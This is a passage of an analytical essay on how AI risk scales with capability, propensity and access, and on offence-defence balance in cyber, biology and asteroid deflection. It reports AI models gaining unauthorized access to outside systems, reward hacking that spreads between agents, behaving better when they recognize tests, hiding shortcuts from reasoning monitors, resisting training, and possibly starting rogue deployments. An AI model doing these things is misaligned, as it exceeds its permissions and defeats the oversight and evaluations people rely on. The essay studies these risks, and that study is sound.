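A model's capability is what it can do. Its propensity for an unwanted behaviour is how often it behaves that way when it has the chance. Its access is what people let it use, such as files, accounts and money, and how long it can run before anyone checks. A mediocre model in charge of a payroll can do more damage than a highly capable one on a computer with no network connection.

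A simple formula for the expected harm is

H = n × p × h,

where n is the number of tasks people give the model, p is the share of tasks in which it seriously misbehaves, and h is the average harm when it does. Capability and access mostly affect n and h, because people give a better model more work and more important work.

Suppose an old model does a million tasks a month and seriously misbehaves in one in 1,000, at an average cost of $100. That makes 1,000 incidents and $100,000 of damage a month. Its successor misbehaves in only one task in 10,000, but people give it ten million tasks a month, many of them on live company systems, and the average incident costs $2,000. There are still 1,000 incidents a month, but they now cost $2 million. The expected harm is 20 times as high, even though the new model misbehaves a tenth as often. The rate of misbehaviour would have had to fall 200-fold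 to keep the harm the same.

Those figures are invented, but one developer has said much the same about a real model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, but probably also the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on harder climbs in more remote places. The company rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and concluded that its safeguards would have to improve faster as models became more capable.

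The "very low" rating covers actions inside an organization that could make a later disaster more likely, such as spoiling safety research or corrupting the training data of future models. It is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### The argument that capable systems will seek power

A reckless agent that breaks things to finish a task does far less harm than an existential catastrophe would. The best-known argument that AI could cause such a catastrophe is that it may seek power, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. A system told to cure a disease would do better with more money and computers, and it would fail if somebody turned it off halfway through. A system that plans well enough may therefore try to gain resources and avoid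 being turned off, whatever its goal is. A more capable system is more likely to think of this and to succeed.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument that applies to idealized systems. Suppose a system can either let itself be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. The argument is weakest in its assumption about goals, because developers don't pick a model's goals at random and can train it to stop when told.

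Power-seeking also has to succeed before it becomes an existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps: (1) people become able to build capable planning agents; (2) they have strong reasons to build them; (3) aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of these systems seek power in harmful ways; (5) they disempower humanity; and (6) this amounts to an existential catastrophe. In 2021 his estimates for the six steps multiplied to about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent. Someone who thought each step 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would get 26 per cent.

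Amodei discusses a version of the argument based on training. If a model trains on a wide variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them, it may learn to seek power in general and then do so in the real world. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In more than a decade of building AI systems, he has found that neat stories about what training will produce are often wrong. The argument also assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal. In his account, models pick up a large range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out every method from the goal.

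There is some direct evidence on the training version. Anthropic checked whether the tasks used to train Mythos Preview would reward seeking power or influence in the wider world. An early version of the model scored each type of task for this out of 100, and none scored above 18. The check kept failing for 0.3 per cent of them, so staff reviewed those by hand and found nothing worrying. If the scores are right, the training gave this model little direct incentive to seek power. But the model was in effect grading its own training tasks, and a separate check for faulty tasks is known to have missed some. Future training may also include more open-ended work, such as running a business for a year, in which acquiring resources is a good strategy.

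Amodei finds a weaker argument more convincing. AI models are unpredictable and develop many kinds of strange behaviour. Some of that behaviour will be destructive, and some will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models get better at long tasks. Even without a general desire for power, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else.

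This argument is harder to refute because it predicts less. It does give a reason to expect more danger from more capable systems, since a system that can act on a strange idea for weeks can do more damage. But it gives no estimate of how often such ideas will arise, and it assumes that developers remain bad at controlling their models.

Some researchers fear that control will fall behind even if it improves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between the two as

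G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale. A widening gap could still be safe if the margin was large to begin with, and a constant gap could already be too wide. They also think it too simple to say that more capable AI means greater danger, because an AI system acting by itself would also need autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards to cause a catastrophe.

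### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger depends mostly on how much access people give an AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to find uses for them, reorganize their work and write new rules. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. In their view, people decide how much power to give a system and don't have to give it more just because it is more capable.

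Narayanan and Kapoor think the power-seeking argument overlooks that an AI system has to prove reliable on smaller jobs before anyone lets it run something important. A system that misread its instructions disastrously would fail at those jobs first. Companies can also restrict what a system may do, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. None of this requires them to be sure of the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be far better than people, especially people using AI tools, at tasks such as persuasion or predicting world events.

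The obvious objection is that a model might behave well on small jobs because somebody is watching, which would make its record a poor guide to what it would do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem for developers to address while building and testing the model. They may be right, but their optimism then depends on tests that can distinguish genuine good behaviour from pretence.

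The evidence on how slowly companies hand over power to AI systems is mixed. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected customers. But its own staff used the model widely and often gave it more access and less supervision than earlier models, because it seemed so reliable. They came to trust it after it performed well, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this took months rather than decades. Competition between developers may shorten that time further.

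The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI overtaking humans very quickly. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived within a few years. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast AI's capabilities will grow and how soon people will rely on them.

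### How long AI systems can work alone

AI capability is growing very fast by the most widely used measure, the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

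These are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked, and a model that fails half the time is too unreliable to be left in charge of much. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which helps to train the model. Models may not have improved as fast at other kinds of work. Still, software is where AI agents have the most access today. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

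Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaving in each hour of work, the chance that it misbehaves at least once during a 27-hour task is 2.7 per cent. To keep the risk per task constant, the hourly rate would have to fall as fast as task length grows.

In early 2026 METR also examined whether AI agents inside the leading companies could already escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and information about how they monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it robust against serious attempts to find it and shut it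 down. It expected agents to become substantially better at this over the following months.

The companies took part voluntarily and could have dropped out without outsiders knowing. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. If these arrangements biased the findings, they probably made the companies look better.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but are improving in the relevant areas. It also finds that experts disagree greatly about how likely such an escape is.

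### Whether models are behaving better

Rising capability would matter less if each new model were also much better behaved. The behavior of Claude models has improved overall, but not with every new model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse in its tests than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than every other earlier Claude model. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

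Anthropic's ratings of the risk have gone up. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be very low, "but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than before. The June rating for Mythos 5 was also very low; a summary had called the risk low, but Anthropic corrected it. In August the company raised its rating to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, kept the new rating, as did the one for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the November rating.

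Anthropic raised its risk rating in August at least partly because it had learned something new about how its models behave, so the increase does not prove that danger rises with capability. The August assessment covered Mythos 5, which had received the lower rating in June, and a somewhat stronger internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

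Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a contractor's mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have been online, then found the fourth among records it had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

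In a fifth incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers this incident and the first three, attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier models.

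Capability, propensity and access all played a part. A weaker model with the same faults would probably have failed to get into any system, and the same model without a connection could not have tried. The low rate of one in 47,000 comes from a particular set of tests, many of which may never have offered the model a way into a real system, so we can't use it to predict what happens when companies run billions of tasks. The models were trying to finish their tasks, and none seemed to be seeking power.

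Other developers also report a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes tests designed to tempt its new model into sabotaging safety monitoring. Argon did not do so, but in rare cases during training it tried to game the way its work was graded.

Testing AI agents one at a time can miss cheating that spreads between them. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents that rarely cheated alone saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent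 of the others.

In the formula at the start of this section, p then depends on what the other agents are doing, so it is no longer a fixed property of the model. A company that measured p with single agents and then ran hundreds together could misestimate it by a factor of 20 or more. Cheating at a task is far less serious than trying to escape control, and it may spread more easily. But many plans for safe AI use some agents to check others, and those plans work best when the agents fail independently.

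### Tests that models can recognize

A model may behave better in a test because it recognizes the test. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert misbehaviour, and the rate of such misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

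Anthropic now looks for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, both inside the model and in its written reasoning. cheema (2026) collects the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 per cent of the behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice the model made. The figure was between 32 and 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic has given almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the test results, or even in which direction.

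We can work out what it might do in a simple case. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, which happens a share q of the time, and misbehaves at its true rate p otherwise. The test will then show a rate of

(1 − q) × p.

With q at 43 per cent, the true rate is about 1.75 times the measured rate, which would be a tolerable error. But the most dramatic tests, such as an apparent chance to escape, may be the easiest for models to recognize. If a model recognized 99 per cent of those, the true rate of the most dangerous behaviour could be 100 times the measured rate.

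Real use is a better guide than staged tests. Anthropic therefore monitors what models do for its own staff, though ordinary work seldom includes the rare and extreme situations that matter most. Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of suspicion that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, has a more basic doubt. He argues that a model as capable as Mythos was almost bound to look aligned, because it had the ability and every incentive to do so.

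Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. This works only if the reasoning is honest, and Google's October report shows how easily training can spoil it. In one training run, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it normally doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

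Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos Preview. A technical error let the model's private reasoning affect its reward in 8 per cent of training episodes. The company knows of no serious harm from this, but it says that, given the errors it found, its training and monitoring fell short of the standard that more capable models will need. In its tests, Mythos Preview was somewhat better than earlier models at hiding what it was doing, though its ability was still low.

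Some recent models have reasoned about how their answers in training will shape them. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects examples from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The motives often look good; GLM-5.3, for instance, reasoned that dishonest shortcuts would teach a future model bad habits. But developers rely on training to correct a model's values, and a model that tries to protect its values from training makes this harder, whether the values are good or bad. So far these are isolated examples, and nobody has shown a model pursuing a consistent hidden plan.

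### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers now base their safety rules on capability thresholds. They promise to strengthen security or safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or to hold back its release until those protections are in place. The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself.

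These frameworks assume that risk rises with capability, which is reasonable for weak models. If a model is incapable of a dangerous action, its motives don't matter. The same reasoning lets developers save time on less capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, notes that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already rated very low. The card also reports no new cause for concern in Opus 5's behavior.

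Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer must argue that the model wouldn't try or that somebody would catch it. Anthropic separately assesses the chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the first is one in 1,000 and the second is one in 100, so the overall chance is one in 100,000. If a new model is equally likely to try but succeeds in one attempt in ten, the risk is ten times as high. Both chances are much harder to measure than whether a model can pass a test of its abilities. Anthropic could once argue that a new model was probably safe because the last one was, but it gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump in capability than earlier releases.

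Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at hiding their actions. It acknowledges limits, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers had only the company's internal report, so they could find gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check whether the underlying results were right.

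Even capability is becoming hard to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself, and is set at roughly double the pace of progress before AI began to help. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company still rated this risk as low, but was less confident because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. He points to a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Because the estimate is so uncertain and so close to the threshold, the decision depends on the judgement of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

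A capability threshold also does not address a weaker model with too much access. If a hospital let a mediocre agent change prescriptions without supervision, this would not trigger any company's framework, because the model would be far below a dangerous level. Narayanan and Kapoor would put much more of the effort into rules for the people who use AI and limits on what they let it control. These measures would also help against a highly capable model, as long as it could not get around the limits.

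## Whether defences grow as fast as the means of attack

If vaccines, software repairs and missile interceptors improved at least as fast as the threats they guard against, a society could become much more powerful without becoming more dangerous.

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to cause harm with how hard it is to prevent or limit it. Military scholars first used the phrase for the cost of capturing territory relative to the cost of holding it, and people now also apply it to hacking and disease. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds several meanings in use, including the incentive to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It argues that judging which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful, because policy should help defenders either way. For existential risk, though, it matters a great deal whether the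 balance shifts towards attackers or defenders as both gain power.

### When both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why the ratio of attack spending to defence spending that an attacker needs to succeed can change as both grow. If attackers always needed three dollars to overcome one dollar of defence, increasing both budgets by the same factor would favour neither side. The paper treats an attacker's expected success as a function of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D, and examines what happens when both rise together.

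Their clearest example is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and repairs them. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender, so the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N.

When both sides get better tools for finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to have nine zero-days, or flaws the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine at 90 and zero at 100.

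Their model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. A border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender has to cover every point, while the attacker can concentrate its troops. With one unit on each side, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three on each side, 1.2 units get through, and with five, none do. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had twice the resources.

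The pattern depends on four conditions. The defender must be able to defend every point fully, and a fully defended point must be safe. At lower levels of spending, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if every point holds.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because the damage keeps growing as both sides grow. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and the defender fires one at each, then on average ten missiles produce two hits and 1,000 produce 200. Three interceptors per missile would cut the 200 hits to eight, but eight nuclear warheads would still be a catastrophe, and a defence that effective could also upset second-strike stability. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

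A shift towards defence also does not always make states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter attacks, and any war is large. A strong offensive advantage makes war more likely but quicker and smaller. The prediction of smaller wars hardly applies to nuclear weapons, since even a quick nuclear war could be more destructive than any other war.

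The main worry for existential risk is the early phase, before defence overtakes attack. A software company can survive attacks through 25 zero-day vulnerabilities on its way to a secure product, but humanity can't recover from extinction, so a later advantage for defence would help little.

### Software in 2026

Few people expect a cyberattack alone to end humanity, but software is still the best place to test the scaling argument. AI has quickly made both attackers and defenders much better at finding flaws, and people are counting the results.

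In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

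Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months.

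Many of those findings are unchecked. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws on the public list, which puts the share fixed at about 4 per cent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and has been openly sceptical of the project, counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger misses many repairs. Even so, people are finding flaws much faster than they are fixing them.

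This matters for the model, which assumes that a defender who finds a flaw removes it. Suppose the defender fixes only a share f of what it finds. The expected number of zero-days becomes

A × (N − fD)/N,

if we count known but unrepaired flaws as well. When both sides find all 100 flaws and the defender has fixed 4 per cent of them, the attacker has 96 left to use. In fact, if f is below one half, the attacker's total never falls, however good both sides become at searching. The later phase that favours defenders disappears. The 4 per cent describes a backlog after seven months and will presumably rise, but the calculation shows that better search tools are not enough.

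Attackers have become faster. Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. This fell from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) to minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), which means that attackers typically struck a week before a patch existed. Organizations, by contrast, took an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in network devices and 74 days to fix those in applications, according to figures from the security company Edgescan collected by SafeBreach (2026).

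The comparison makes things look somewhat worse than they are, because the attack figure covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. AI also can't explain most of the trend. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures, not directly from AI.

AI's part in attacks has grown since then. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day attack program that the company believes criminals developed with AI. They had planned to use it widely, but Google may have stopped them in time. Patches can also help attackers. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports on a system that uses published patches to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. Attackers may not even need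 to see the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the patch was public.

Organizations that own their code and can update it quickly have probably gained ground on attackers. Anthropic says businesses using one of its publicly available models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own software. Organizations with old equipment or few specialists have probably lost ground. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if defenders invest, which many ordinary companies don't.

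There is little sign of a disaster so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. People are also working through the backlog. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the software company has repaired 400 open-source flaws. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to make code harder to attack than ever, after a "critical window of risk". Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted the same pattern, though deSouza runs Google's security business and has products to sell for the risky period.

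Defensive AI may also create new openings for attackers. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which the attacker gains more from each further investment as the defender uses more AI. In this model, a defender who starts with an advantage can lose some of it by spending more.

### Vaccines, early warning and clean air

A software company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and then people have to be injected with it.

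Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. One widely cited estimate is that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. But about 1.5 million people had already died by the day of that authorization, counting only reported deaths. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the genome, so nearly all the delay came after a vaccine had been designed.

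The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine to 100 days. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly the disease spreads. An outbreak that begins with 100 people and doubles every five days would reach a billion infections in about 116 days if nothing slowed it. A vaccine approved on day 100 would come too late for most of those people. If masks and closures lengthened the doubling time to 15 days, reaching a billion infections would take nearly a year.

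Early detection also gives people more time to respond. If cases double every five days, noticing the outbreak two weeks sooner means finding it at about a seventh of the size. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage, which might reveal a new disease before doctors recognize it. That would matter most for an infection that spreads long before people become ill, such as HIV, which circulated in people for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

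Vaccines and most drugs protect against particular pathogens, but an attacker can choose among many or alter one, so a defender who tries to prepare for each possible pathogen may never cover them all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that even a very capable AI model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work.

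Filters and ultraviolet lamps work against almost any airborne pathogen, including ones nobody has seen before, so defenders can protect a finite number of buildings instead of preparing for each pathogen separately. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, lamps using a wavelength thought to be fairly safe for skin and eyes removed more than 98 per cent of airborne bacteria.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and 80 per cent of infections come from shared indoor air. If every building had equipment that prevented 90 per cent of the infections from shared air, each person would infect only 3 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.84 others, and the outbreak would shrink. If the equipment covered only half of the shared-air infections, each person would infect 1.92 others, and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly. As on the fortified border, the large gain comes when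 coverage is nearly complete.

Cleaning the air is harder in real buildings than in test chambers. A randomized trial of germicidal lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at most a modest fall in respiratory infections. People also catch diseases at close range, by breathing in air before it has passed a lamp. Still, cleaning the air is one of the few defences that an attacker can't get round by choosing a different virus, and nobody can use an air filter as a weapon.

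### Deutsch's claim that problems are soluble

David Deutsch would regard all of this as a matter of missing knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that someone with the right knowledge can make any physical change that the laws of nature allow. Preventing a plague or moving an asteroid breaks no law of physics, so on his view there must be a way to learn how to do it. He thinks problems are inevitable, because no society can foresee everything, but that they can be solved.

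This is why Deutsch doesn't think a society could make itself safe by stopping progress. It would still face dangers it hadn't foreseen, with fewer means of dealing with them. He also thinks open societies can stay ahead of their enemies, who tend to suppress criticism and so learn more slowly.

The history of natural dangers supports him. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed almost nobody since vaccination eradicated it. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. No earlier society could have eradicated smallpox or changed an asteroid's orbit. In about a billion years the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, and only a very advanced civilization could survive that.

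But even if a problem is soluble, people may not solve it in time. Deutsch accepts this, and offers no guarantee of survival. A solution to engineered plagues may come ten years after the first such plague. People usually learn by correcting their mistakes, which they could not do after an extinction. Deutsch's point about open societies is also strongest for rival states, since an individual with a copied genome or a downloaded AI model can use knowledge that an open society created.

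Natural extinction risk is also so low, by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimates, that eliminating it would be worth less over the next hundred years than avoiding a modest human-made risk. The comparison is quite different over a billion years, but only if civilization survives that long.

### Asteroid deflection as a weapon

Some defences can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Ignoring Earth's gravity, about 100 asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits the planet. A strong enough deflection system would therefore offer many more chances to cause an impact than to prevent one.

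In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit Earth in the next century. If a deflection system had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such an impact through malice or error, it would do more harm than good over that period.

Even a small chance that someone would use deflection technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth could outweigh the natural risk of an impact, because that risk is so small. Such an attack would be a strange choice, since it would take years, astronomers might see it coming, and any state able to do it could build nuclear weapons more easily. One sensible answer is to build telescopes now and a deflection system only if they find an asteroid on course to hit Earth. Telescopes can't redirect asteroids, and the warning for a large one would probably be long.

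### From techno-optimism to defensive acceleration

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a much stronger claim than Deutsch. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. It says that slowing down AI would cause deaths, and lists "existential risk" among the ideas of what it describes as a campaign against progress.

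Most of Andreessen's examples are good. Electric light, vaccines and high-yield crops did solve terrible problems. But in every case people survived the problem long enough to solve it, so we can't learn much from them about dangers that allow no second attempt. Andreessen also gives no reason to expect that a free market will produce defences before weapons.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied a month later with *My techno-optimism*. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, air filtration and early detection of disease. The cryptocurrency wallet company imToken explains that the "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy. Buterin wants protection that doesn't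 depend on handing power to one authority, so his approach differs from Bostrom's proposals for surveillance.

His update in January 2025 went further. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) summarizes two proposals for AI: legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use it, and the ability to impose a "soft pause" on the world's computer hardware, cutting available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. He saw the pause as a way to gain a year or two in an emergency. The proposal is striking from an optimist because it implies that defences against AI might not be ready in time. It would also need much central control over hardware, which fits awkwardly with decentralization.

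### Choosing which technologies come first

Bostrom had proposed a similar idea, differential technological development, in 2002. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues expanded it into a general approach for research funders and regulators, which they renamed in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Funders can support three kinds of technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but limit the harm. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefits with less danger.

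Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an example of how much the order of inventions could matter. There is no obvious reason people had to invent long-range ships before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European voyages brought to the Americas.

Changing the order of development helps by shortening the time when a weapon exists without a defence against it. Suppose a weapon will arrive ten years before the defence, and each year in between carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 2 per cent. Research that brings the defence forward by four years reduces the total to 1.2 per cent. If the same research also brings the weapon forward by three years, the risk falls only to 1.8 per cent, and if it brings the weapon forward by five, the risk rises to 2.2 per cent.

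To use this approach, people must predict whether a technology will mostly help or harm, how it will interact with others, and whether their funding or rules will speed up or delay its arrival. The record of such predictions is poor. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

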